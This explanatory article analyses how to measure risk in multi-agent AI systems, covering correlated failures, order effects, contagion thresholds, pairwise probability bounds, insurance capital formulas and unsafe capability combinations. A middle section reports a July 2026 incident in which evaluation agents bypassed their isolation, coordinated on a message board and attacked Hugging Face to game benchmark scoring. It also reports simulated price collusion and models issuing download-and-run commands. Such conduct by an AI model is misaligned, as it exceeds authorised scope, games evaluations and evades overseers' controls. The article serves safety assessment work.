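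IE-Prop's advantage over noisy-OR is less clear. Noisy-OR scored higher in 12 of the same 54 settings. Nine of those 12 used the largest model, so each method scored higher in half of that model's 18 settings. Noisy-OR also scored higher on WebQA in chains of the largest model. When Ganguly and colleagues applied IE-Prop to a benchmark it hadn't been trained on, the difference from noisy-OR was within the margin of error in seven of nine comparisons, and each method scored higher in one of the other two. Since even the largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, the tests give little guidance about which method would work better for the agents that companies now deploy.

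The learned effects aren't causal either. If δ⁰ and δ¹ described correct and wrong senders, swapping them should make the predictions worse. It did in chains, but in hierarchies it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.28. Adding the senders' true labels during training corrected this without noticeably improving the final predictions. An assessor therefore shouldn't read δ¹ as the damage from a sender's errors, or expect fixing the sender to reduce the risk by that amount.

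IE-Prop also needs the receiver's output before it can estimate the receiver's risk, whereas noisy-OR can update its estimate as each message arrives. For a system risk score, an assessor could average IE-Prop's estimates over many finished runs. This average is more useful when nobody has marked the runs' final answers as right or wrong, since counting the wrong answers is simpler and more accurate if they have been marked.

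### The same agents in a different order

If every later agent copies the first one's answer, a chain of agents A, B and C has a risk of 0.02 when A goes first and 0.10 when C does. Neither the maximum nor the unweighted mean changes with the order. Wang and Mannby's simulated chain had a milder form of the same problem, and giving the final agent access to the source removed all of its errors.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested the effect of order on 5,760 artificial loan applications. Four agents running on the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In a chain, each agent saw the application and all earlier outputs, and the last agent made the decision. In a parallel panel, the four agents assessed each application separately, and a judge agent combined their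 recommendations. The applications and the four roles' instructions stayed the same throughout.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate in a chain | Highest approval rate in a chain | Approval rate of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | – |

Chains that started with the risk manager approved the fewest applications, and those that started with the data scientist approved the most. When the roles acted alone, their approval rates were much closer. With this many applications, chance would usually move an approval rate by only about one percentage point.

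A panel has no order, but the smallest model's panel had a different problem. It approved 95 percent of applicants with low credit scores and 100 percent of the rest, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups. Chains of the same model approved 73 percent of applicants with low scores and 88 percent of those with high scores. With Llama 70B, the panel's approval rate rose from 75 to 90 percent as credit scores improved.

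Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make these problems worse. In their chains, agents on the larger models agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors, which is close to the extreme case in which everyone copies the first agent. Agents on the small model agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors. But the gap between the best and worst orders was 59 percentage points for the small model and about 22 for each of the large ones, so by this measure the larger models were less sensitive to order.

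The experiment is good evidence that changing the order can change what the same agents decide, at least for these older open-weight models. It doesn't show which order is safest, because it measured approval rates, and a system can do harm either by approving a bad loan or by refusing a good one. To find out, an assessor has to repeat the test with cases whose right answers are known, in the order the system will use.

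### When agents respond to the whole group

In larger systems, an agent may react to what most of the others are doing instead of to one sender. Trading agents, for example, may sell because other agents are selling. Nagaraj and Lee add this to their model of agents that share a shock *J* and have independent losses ξₖ. Each agent now also takes on a share λ of the average loss of the others, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1:

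Lₖ = J + λ × (average loss of the other agents) + ξₖ

Averaging both sides over all agents gives an equation with the average loss on both sides, because every agent's loss appears equally often in the others' averages. Solving it gives:

average loss = (J + average of the ξₖ) / (1 − λ)

The factor 1 / (1 − λ) is called the *social multiplier*. With λ = 0.5, a loss of 1 leads to a response of 0.5, which leads to another 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. If each agent is tested alone, the mean of their scores is then half the average loss in the system.

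The multiplier scales up existing risk, including the floor that a common shock puts under the expected shortfall. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, this floor is 0.75 without mutual response and 1.875 with λ = 0.6. But a constant λ doesn't create tail risk by itself. Without a common shock, the independent losses still average out in a large system, so mutual response raises the average loss but the worst runs are no worse than the average one.

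Tail risk appears if agents respond more strongly to one another under stress. Suppose there is no common shock and no shared model, and the independent losses average 0.15. λ is 0.1 in normal periods but 0.6 in the 3 percent of periods with stress. In a large system, the average loss is then 0.15 / 0.9 = 0.167 in normal periods and 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 under stress. The overall mean is 0.173. The worst 5 percent of periods consist of the 3 percent with stress and 2 percent without, so the expected shortfall is 0.292. Replacing every agent's base model wouldn't reduce the expected shortfall, because the dependence comes from how the agents respond to one another.

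Dividing the agents into groups that respond only to their own members reduces the excess of the expected shortfall over the mean, but slowly. The excess falls from 0.119 for a single group to 0.023 for 16 groups and 0.011 for 64. This reduction also depends on the groups facing stress at different times, which is unlikely if the stress is a market-wide crisis.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the link between stress and response as a conjecture. They summarise an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who had language models play a trading game that economists had earlier run with finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They copied others against their own information in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. Models told to maximise profit began to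 copy others when copying was profitable, but they left most such opportunities unused. λ therefore seems to depend on the operator's instructions. No experiment has yet measured whether λ rises under stress.

### When a single failure spreads

A compromised agent can also compromise others, for example through shared passwords. Suppose each agent has *c* connections on average and a failure passes along each with probability *q*. One failing agent then causes about β = cq further failures, each of which causes another β, and so on. If β is below 1, the average total number of failures is about 1 + β + β² + …, or 1 / (1 − β). With β = 0.8, about five agents fail on average, including the first, whether the system has a thousand agents or a million.

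If β is above 1, a failure can spread through the whole system. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the share S of agents that it reaches in a large network with random connections. An agent escapes only if no failure reaches it through any of its connections, which has probability e^(−βS). The share that doesn't escape therefore satisfies:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

| β | Share of agents reached if the failure takes off | Average share over all starting points |
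|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% |
| 1.6 | 64% | 41% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 63% |

The two columns differ because some failures die out early. At β = 1.6, a failure that starts at a random agent spreads widely with probability 0.64, and if it does, it reaches 64 percent of agents.

Isolated tests give agents the same scores on both sides of the threshold. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of being the first to fail. If β is 0.8, the expected number of failing agents is about 0.5 a day. If β is 1.6, it is about 41 a day. To tell which figure applies, an assessor needs to know how many connections the agents have and how easily failures spread through them.

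Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that persuade others to take a harmful action, without a technical break-in. If persuaded agents spread the failure by both routes, β is the sum of the two routes' figures. A system with 0.8 for each is below the threshold on either route alone, but its combined β of 1.6 is above it. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, the threshold depends on the larger of the two figures, and this system stays just below it. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that auditors use the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

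Dividing a system into isolated parts limits how far a failure can spread. With β = 2, a failure that starts in one place reaches at most about 80 percent of an undivided system, 20 percent of a system split into four equal parts and 5 percent of one split into sixteen. But the barriers have to block messages as well as technical access, and they don't help if an attacker starts in every part at once. The formulas assume large random networks, whereas real systems often have a few agents with many connections.

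### Harm that no single agent would cause

A group of agents can also cause harm when each agent does its own task competently. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures in 15 simulated settings. It keeps the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and changes only the conditions under which they interact, such as who can talk to whom, which agent appears to have authority, and what the incentives are.

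In a simulated market, sellers drifted towards high prices without any explicit channel for agreeing on them. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop this when it was still profitable. In group discussions, agents settled on the majority view even when the moderator had initially opposed it. When one agent appeared to have authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and followed its view.

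These failures are hard to express as a combination of per-agent risks. A seller that charges a high price hasn't failed at its task, so the assessor has to measure an outcome of the group, as with the compensation cap. Here that outcome is the market price.

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack.

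Many agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

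When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that it was outside their tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The 90 percent figure does not isolate peer influence, because the agents had much else in common. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5 percent, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), a member of the investigation. The agents also worked on the same benchmark and often faced the same obstacle. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on it may have been unusually easy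 to persuade. He still thinks that the group made individual agents' behaviour worse, since some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared weakness, contagion and mutual response can all produce the same pattern in a system's overall losses. Telling these causes apart requires changing who can communicate with whom and comparing the results. For this incident, that would mean running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the message board. METR had no access to the internal model, so it couldn't make that comparison for the agents that did most of the work.

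## Are pairwise terms enough to describe the interaction?

A pairwise rule adds one figure for every two agents to the agents' individual scores. If pᵢ is the probability that agent i fails and pᵢⱼ the probability that agents i and j fail in the same run, the general form is:

system score = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + b₁₂p₁₂ + b₁₃p₁₃ + …

The weights a and b depend on the harm. For two agents, single weights of 1 and a pair weight of −1 give the exact probability that at least one fails, because a run in which both fail would otherwise count twice. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, single weights of 1 and pair weights of 2 make the rule exact for any number of agents.

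Counting each agent's failures gives the single terms. The counts should preferably come from runs of the whole system, because agents that influence one another fail at different rates there than alone. Counting the runs in which both agents fail gives the pair terms. The same log covers every pair, but joint failures can be rare. If A and B fail together in 0.1 percent of runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of including no joint failure. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 100,000 runs.

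Pairwise terms are appealing because their number grows slowly as agents are added. Ten agents have 10 single terms and 45 pair terms, while their full joint distribution has 1,023 free quantities. Seventeen agents have 153 single and pair terms in total, compared with 131,071 free quantities in the full joint distribution.

### How far pairs narrow the range

Given the individual scores of A, B and C, the probability that at least one fails is between 0.10 and 0.17. Suppose that A and B fail together with probability 0.001, A and C with 0.002, and B and C with 0.005, the same values as for independent agents.

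Subtracting all three pairwise terms from the sum of the risks gives 0.17 − 0.008 = 0.162. This is Bonferroni's second-order lower bound, which *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) lists among the standard bounds. A run with one or two failures counts once in this total, a run with three counts zero times (three failures minus three pairs), and a run with four counts −2 times. The total therefore never exceeds the probability of at least one failure.

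Hunter's upper bound subtracts the joint probabilities of fewer pairs. If the agents are points, and lines connect them all without forming a loop, the bound subtracts only the pairs joined by a line. In a run with *k* failures, at most *k* − 1 lines join failed agents, so the run still counts at least once and the total is never too low. The best lines join the pairs that fail together most often. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) describes a greedy search for them, which takes the most frequent pair first and skips any pair that would close a loop. Here the lines are B–C and A–C, and the bound is 0.17 − 0.007 = 0.163.

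Including the pairwise terms therefore reduces the width of the range from 0.07 to 0.001. The robot study also uses a version of Hunter's bound that joins only consecutive steps, so a chain of ten agents needs 9 pairs instead of 45. For A, B and C in that order, this version gives 0.164.

Hunter's bound also remains valid when a test has undercounted joint failures. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) cites a proof that no better upper bound exists if an assessor knows only a minimum probability that each pair fails together. When the pair figures are exact, a linear program can sometimes do better. It treats the probability of every combination of failures as an unknown and finds the highest and lowest system risk that fit the known figures. In one of the paper's examples with four events, Hunter's bound is 0.80 and the linear program gives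 0.784. The number of unknowns doubles with each added agent, so this method works only for small systems.

For three agents, the only unknown left is the probability that all three fail. The table shows what remains undetermined without that probability, first for the pair figures above and then for pairs with a correlation of 0.40, the value Begin and colleagues found for agents running different models.

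| Failure that causes the harm | Pair figures as if independent | Correlation of 0.40 in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent | 0.162–0.163 | 0.119–0.120 |
| At least two agents | 0.006–0.008 | 0.037–0.039 |
| All three agents | 0–0.001 | 0.012–0.013 |

In the first column, the pairwise terms almost completely determine the probability that at least one agent fails, but they barely constrain the probability that all three fail. In the second column, they determine all three rows because A seldom fails alone. They also imply that a majority vote would be nearly twice as risky as A by itself.

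Larger systems are less kind. Suppose 100 agents each fail in 1 percent of runs, and every two agents fail together in 0.01 percent, as independent agents would. Three very different systems have these figures, if chance decides which agents fail in a given run:

- The agents are fully independent, and 63 percent of runs contain a failure.
- Exactly one agent fails in 99 percent of runs, and all 100 fail in another 0.01 percent. Then 99 percent of runs contain a failure.
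- Exactly two agents fail in 49.5 percent of runs, and one fails in another 1 percent. Then 50.5 percent of runs contain a failure.

The second system reaches Hunter's bound. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that such a system always exists when every pair is independent. They also prove that the plain union bound is then at most a third higher than the tight bound, so learning that all pairs are independent can lower the worst-case figure by at most a quarter. With ten such agents instead of 100, the range is only 9.55 to 9.91 percent, so the wide range with 100 agents comes from having many failures per run, not from the method.

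Adding figures for groups of three can lower the upper limit. For the 100 agents, it drops from 99 to 67 percent if triples also fail together as often as independent agents would. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that are often tighter still by using each group's own probability instead of only the totals. But with 100 agents, this means estimating probabilities for 161,700 triples.

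Figures for pairs of agents may also contradict one another if they come from separate tests. For example, three agents can't each fail in half of the runs if no two ever fail together, because their failures would add up to 150 percent of the runs. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that checking pair figures for such contradictions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large system.

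### The correlation matrix in insurance regulation

European insurers have used a pairwise rule for years. They must hold enough capital to cover their unexpected losses in all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. The standard formula calculates a requirement S for each type of risk, such as falling markets or defaulting borrowers, and combines them with a table of correlations ρ:

overall requirement = √( sum of ρᵢⱼ × Sᵢ × Sⱼ over all i and j )

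Each risk has a correlation of 1 with itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets the correlations between five main types of risk at 0, 0.25 or 0.5. If an insurer needs €100 million for each type, the formula gives €308 million. It would give the plain sum of €500 million if the correlations between types were all 1, and €224 million if they were all 0.

The formula is the usual rule for the standard deviation of a sum. It also works for value at risk if the losses are jointly normal with mean zero, because the 99.5th percentile is then always 2.58 standard deviations. CEIOPS, then the EU's committee of insurance supervisors, notes that the same holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions (CEIOPS, 2010).

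Agent failures are not like this. The two agents from earlier each lose $100 in 4 percent of runs, and never in the same run. Each has a value at risk of $0 at the 95 percent level, so the formula gives $0 for the system whatever the correlation, but the system's true value at risk is $100.

Insurance losses don't fit well either. CEIOPS gives the example of two independent risks whose losses are capped, for instance by reinsurance. Each has a value at risk of 0.20, and a simulation puts the total at about 0.34. With a correlation ρ of 0, the formula gives only 0.28. Matching the simulation requires a ρ of 0.445, and with a higher cap ρ must be negative. CEIOPS therefore recommends adjusting ρ until the formula matches the combined risk, rather than treating it as a true correlation. But to fit ρ for a pair, someone must already know the pair's combined risk. CEIOPS adds that with more than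 two risks, looking at individual pairs isn't enough to minimise the error.

CEIOPS's successor, EIOPA, lists the formula's premises in *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014). One is that linear correlations fully capture the dependence between risks. EIOPA acknowledges that many insurance risks break this assumption, because their distributions are skewed or because extreme losses tend to coincide. CEIOPS had pointed to the financial crisis, when property and share prices fell and credit spreads widened together, although they had shown little dependence in good times.

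Insurers also apply the formula twice, first within each type of risk and then across types. Baione, De Angelis and Granito (2018), in *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the solvency 2 standard formula*, point out that the result generally doesn't correspond to any joint distribution, because some correlations are never specified. For example, nobody has specified the correlation between share prices and the rate at which customers cancel life policies. A company that scored its agents by department and then combined the departments would have the same problem. Baione and colleagues still accept the figure as an indicator, because it rises when an insurer takes on more risk.

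A score like this can also change when the risk hasn't, because the correlations it uses can be revised. An EU revision cuts the correlation between credit-spread risk and falling interest rates to 0.25, and the law firm Ashurst expects this to lower the capital requirement for insurers with large bond holdings. The revision applies from 30 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026).

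### RiskRank and the Choquet integral

The Choquet integral, the kind of average on which RiskRank draws, needs a weight for nearly every possible group of inputs in its general form, but a simpler version stops at pairs. Each agent has an overall importance v, and these add up to 1. Each pair has an interaction I between −1 and 1. For risks x, the score is the sum of:

- (vᵢ − half the sum of agent i's interactions, ignoring their signs) × xᵢ, for every agent
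- Iᵢⱼ × the smaller of xᵢ and xⱼ, for every pair with a positive interaction
- |Iᵢⱼ| × the larger of xᵢ and xⱼ, for every pair with a negative interaction

A positive interaction suits two symptoms that are worrying only when they occur together, while a negative interaction suits two warning signs when either one alone is bad enough.

Suppose A, B and C are equally important, and only B and C interact, with I = 0.2. A keeps its weight of 0.333, while B and C drop to 0.233 each, so the single terms add up to 0.042. The pair term adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, for a total of 0.052. With I = −0.2, the pair term is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 and the total is 0.062. The plain mean is 0.057. All three values must lie between 0.02 and 0.10 because the Choquet integral is an averaging function, so no choice of interactions can produce the any-failure probability of 0.162.

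Mezei and Sarlin built RiskRank on this version, but replaced the smaller of the two risks with the product of both. The smaller value doesn't change when the higher risk rises, which contradicts the idea that risk spreads through a network. They also used only positive interactions. In the example, the pair term becomes 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001 and the total falls to 0.043.

The product of two probabilities is never more than their average, so if the importance weights stay the same, a stronger interaction can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. If A, B and C all had a risk of 0.05, RiskRank would give the system a score of 0.0405, lower than the risk of any single agent. Mezei and Sarlin objected to the product rule for this reason. For the risk of a single country, they suggest a variant that avoids the problem by giving the country's own risk a weight of 1, adding its neighbours'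 contributions and capping the total at 1. An assessor could do the same for one agent and the agents that feed it.

RiskRank was tested on banking crises in Europe. Each country's own risk came from a model with 14 economic indicators, and the links between countries came from banks' claims on other countries. For crises 5 to 12 quarters ahead, RiskRank raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921. With missed crises weighted four times as heavily as false alarms, it cut false alarms from 129 to 92 in 1,147 calm periods, but missed 25 of 139 pre-crisis periods instead of 23.

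So the links were informative, but the pair terms added little. Mezei and Sarlin report that the joint effects of two countries were mostly negligible. The improvement came largely from adding each neighbour's risk separately, which requires network data but no interaction terms for pairs of inputs.

### When every pair looks independent

Pairwise terms can miss a dependence among three agents. Suppose the agents' failures depend on two fair coin tosses. Agent A fails if the first coin shows heads, B fails if the second does, and C fails if the coins differ. Each agent fails half the time, and any two fail independently of each other. Yet all three never fail together, because the coins match whenever A and B both fail. If C instead fails when the coins match, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time.

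| | At least one fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| C fails when the coins differ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three are independent | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| C fails when the coins match | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Ramachandra and Natarajan trace such examples to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. Every pairwise rule gives the three systems the same score, but a majority vote is three times as likely to fail in the first system as in the third.

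Real agents can respond to a combination of inputs even when no single input affects them. Suppose a receiver reads reports from two senders and is wrong 2 percent of the time, unless both reports are wrong in the same way, in which case it is wrong 60 percent of the time. Testing it with one wrong report at a time shows no effect from either sender and gives a predicted risk of 0.02. If the senders make the same error together 10 percent of the time and are otherwise both right, the true risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.078. A test can detect this only if both reports are wrong in the same way, and the rule needs a term for all three agents.

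### Safe agents, unsafe combinations

The examples so far concern failures, but agents can also cause harm by pooling abilities that are harmless separately. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A rule adds a new capability once all its prerequisites are present. An agent can reach the capabilities it already has and any that repeated use of the rules adds. An agent or group is safe if it can't reach any forbidden capability.

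Spera's proof that safe agents can form an unsafe group needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't apply the rule, so each is safe alone, but together they reach f. For example, one agent may be able to read customer files but not send anything out, while another can send messages but can't read the files.

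This can't happen if every rule has one prerequisite, because each step then starts from a capability that one of the agents could reach alone. Spera calls models with such rules pairwise, since each rule links one capability to one other, and concludes that they can't represent the danger. This limit concerns pairs of capabilities. A term for a pair of *agents* can still record the leak, which an assessor can discover by testing the file reader and the sender together.

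Pairwise terms miss a risk when its prerequisites are spread over three agents. Suppose one agent can register a new payee, another can enter a payment, and a third can approve it. Sending money to a stranger takes all three, so every single-agent and pairwise term is zero, and so is any score built from them. If the agent that enters payments could also approve them, two agents would be enough and a pair test would find the problem. Whether pairwise terms are enough depends on the smallest number of agents that together hold all the prerequisites.

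Spera's test for larger groups is based on capabilities rather than the number of agents. It lists the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, and a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. The list can be very long. The test also relies on someone having written down every relevant rule, and it assumes that agents share all their capabilities. It shows whether the group could reach a forbidden outcome, but not how probable that outcome is.

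Security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions, as Spera acknowledges. Spera examined 900 AI tool-use sequences from two benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure includes harmless steps, such as comparing the price of a trip after finding both flights and hotels. It also doesn't separate steps with two prerequisites from steps with three or more, the distinction that matters most for deciding whether pairwise terms are enough.

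### How often do safe skills combine badly?

The best measurement so far comes from *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. They run inside one agent, but the same logic applies to several agents that share their tools.

A scanner checked each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. Wang and colleagues then defined ten forbidden combinations of two or three capabilities. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them (22.25 percent) because the two skills together had every capability in a forbidden combination.

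Most of the matches were false. The scanner searched for telltale words, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as access to credentials. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. After weighting for how common each combination was, they judged 18.2 percent of the matches to be real risks (95 percent confidence interval 11.3 to 27.4 percent).

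Turning this into a share of pairs takes another assumption, because one pair can match several combinations. If flagged pairs are real risks as often as individual matches are, then 18.2 percent of the 22.25 percent of pairs with a flag are risky, which is 4.05 percent of all pairs, or about 8,600. Wang and colleagues note that the real matches may cluster in fewer pairs, which would make the true share lower. The share could also be higher, but each risky pair has at least one real match, so the estimated 14,400 real matches allow at most 6.8 percent of pairs to be risky. Sampling error affects this limit too, which ranges from about 4 to 10 percent.

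The estimate also depends on one reviewer, who saw the language models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The models may have been right each time, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdicts may have swayed the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues tested only pairs, and they list this as a limitation. It matters less than it seems for their own ten combinations, because each combination of three capabilities contains a shorter one that is also on the list. For instance, "read credentials, use the network and start programs" contains "read credentials and use the network". Any larger set of skills that completes a forbidden combination must therefore contain a single skill or a pair that does. This would no longer be true if someone added a combination like the three-step payment, in which every part is harmless without the other two.

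A flag shows only that an agent has the means to do harm. To test whether models would act on it, Wang and colleagues chose 13 flagged pairs that all include the same popular note-taking skill. The two skills in each pair could together download and run a program. The researchers directly asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this three times for each pair. It issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the file in 36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 issued neither command in the matching trials. In a later test of three pairs, Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command but never the command to run the file. All of these are older models, and the researchers recorded the commands without checking whether they would have worked.

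So 13 of the 47,075 flagged pairs led to tool calls in the main trials, but those 13 were hand-picked and the request was explicit. A control experiment suggests that the pairs weren't the cause. Wang and colleagues gave the same request to six models from other companies and changed only which skills were installed. These models had no tools to use, so the researchers judged their written answers:

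| Installed skills | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The note-taking skill only | 12 of 18 |
| The partner skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models were no more willing to act on a harmful request with the flagged pair installed than with two unrelated skills. The control didn't include Haiku, so Haiku's behaviour might depend more on the installed skills. For the models in the control, a pair term should represent only what the two skills make possible. A model's willingness to act on harmful requests is a separate quantity, and an assessor who adds it again for every flagged pair would count the same weakness many times.

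## What is lost when the result is a single number?

A rule with pair terms uses more information than the mean does, but it still outputs one number. Some people object that reducing interaction-dependent risk to a single number loses information. This objection can mean three different things, only some of which concern interaction.

No function of the per-agent scores gives the system risk. The scores of A, B and C, for example, fit any-failure probabilities from 0.10 to 0.17. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, therefore recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds. Failures that arise from interaction often take time to build up, and question-and-answer tests generally miss them. The result of a system test can still be a single number. If at least one agent fails in 145 of 1,000 runs, the estimated any-failure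 probability is 0.145, which reflects every interaction in those runs.

The objection can also mean that any single number discards detail. That is true too, but it applies equally to the maximum and the mean. It takes seven numbers to specify the joint distribution of three agents' failures, and many different sets of seven give the same any-failure probability of 0.145. The lost detail matters only if it would change someone's decision.

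Finally, no single number can rank all systems acceptably if people won't trade some harms against each other. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between exposed customer records, dollars and compliance breaches. Suppose system P loses $10,000 a year and exposes no records, while system Q loses $2,000 and exposes 50 records. P is worse if an exposed record counts as less than $160, and Q is worse if it counts as more. People who refuse to set a rate can't rank P against Q, but they can still say that a system that loses $12,000 and exposes 60 records is worse than both. The same problem arises with a single agent, so interaction isn't the cause.

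### When expected loss is enough

A single score can take full account of interaction if the assessor has a full joint model and everyone concerned agrees on one loss function, which assigns a loss to every outcome. That score is the expected loss. When damage grew with the square of the number of failures, for example, the expected damage from A, B and C was $170, $186 or $350, depending on how often they failed together. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss needs no other figure to choose between systems.

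Other decisions need other figures. Take two systems that each have an expected loss of $1 million a year. One loses $1 million every year, and the other has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $100 million:

| Measure (losses in $ millions) | Loses 1 every year | Loses 100 with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | 1 | 20 |
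| Expected square of the yearly loss | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of a loss above 50 in some year out of ten | 0% | 9.6% |

A company with reserves of $50 million can budget for the steady loss, but the rare one would bankrupt it. An insurer that covers 10,000 independent systems with the rare loss can treat the two kinds almost alike. It should expect to pay about $10 billion a year, with a standard deviation of about $1 billion. (This no longer holds if the systems share a cause of failure, since adding systems doesn't dilute a common shock.)

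The company could include its fear of bankruptcy in the loss function, for instance by squaring the losses. The resulting single number would suit the company's decision, but the insurer would need a different one.

The argument for expected loss also requires a full joint model. Without one, an assessor may know only that the risk lies in a range, such as 0.10 to 0.17. Reporting the top of the range is cautious, but readers then can't tell how much of the figure comes from missing information.

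### How much does a summary miss?

Nagaraj and Lee give a way to measure what a summary leaves out. Let R be the system's risk in a given period, calculated from a detailed model, and let x be a few observed drivers, such as how many agents share a base model. The best prediction of R from x, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is the average of R over all periods with the same x. The law of total variance then splits the variation in R into two parts:

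Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)]

The first term is the variance that the drivers explain. The second term, the residual, is the variance that remains among periods with the same x. It is zero only if the drivers completely determine the risk.

For example, suppose an assessor knows whether a system is busy but not whether its shared search tool is faulty. On quiet days the risk is 0.02 with a working tool and 0.06 with a faulty one. On busy days it is 0.08 with a working tool and 0.12 with a faulty one. If all four cases are equally common, the best predictions are 0.04 for quiet days and 0.10 for busy days. The explained variance is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the residual variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the summary captures 69 percent of the variance.

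The same method shows what is lost by using only per-agent scores. Suppose three equally common systems all have the per-agent scores of A, B and C, but have any-failure probabilities of 0.10, 0.145 and 0.17. The scores explain none of the variance in these probabilities, and neither does any rule that uses only the scores.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, three observed drivers explained 95 percent of the variance in risk. When the researchers added a hidden factor, those drivers explained 53 percent, and the residual rose from 0.09 to 1.53. Nagaraj and Lee describe the residual as a measurement of the hidden factor rather than noise, but it also includes noise, which accounted for all of the original 0.09.

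A rare danger can also leave only a small residual. If a hidden fault added 10 units of risk in one period out of 1,000, it would contribute a variance of only 0.10, about the same as the simulation noise. Yet 10 units is more than seven times the standard deviation of the risk without the fault.

Calculating the residual requires the detailed risk R for at least a sample of periods, and the residual doesn't show what the summary is missing. To find out whether the missing part is interaction, Nagaraj and Lee suggest comparing many systems and adding the average number of other agents each agent can address as a new driver. If this improves predictions for new systems, interaction probably matters. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the sample may be too small or the driver too crude.

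### A set instead of a score

Researchers who study systemic risk in banking have proposed replacing the single number with a set of capital allocations. Suppose two companies run the agents in one system, and in a bad year the agents cost the first company $60 and the second $40. If the companies can't share money, total reserves of $100 are enough only if the first holds $60 and the second $40. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) points out that a total capital requirement doesn't specify how to divide the capital among the members. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015) defines systemic risk as the set of all capital allocations that make the outcome acceptable. In this example, the set contains every allocation that gives the first company at least $60 and the second at least $40. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) uses the same kind of set,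 with a function that models how the institutions interact.

Nagaraj and Lee adapt this idea to AI agents, with safety controls in place of capital. They define the measure for a single agent, but the same steps work for a system:

1. List the kinds of harm, such as financial loss, exposed data and compliance breaches.
2. Set a limit on the expected shortfall of each kind, and on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe.
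3. For every combination of controls, calculate the harm that would remain. The controls are human review, the ability to reverse actions, and prevention, which makes certain actions impossible.
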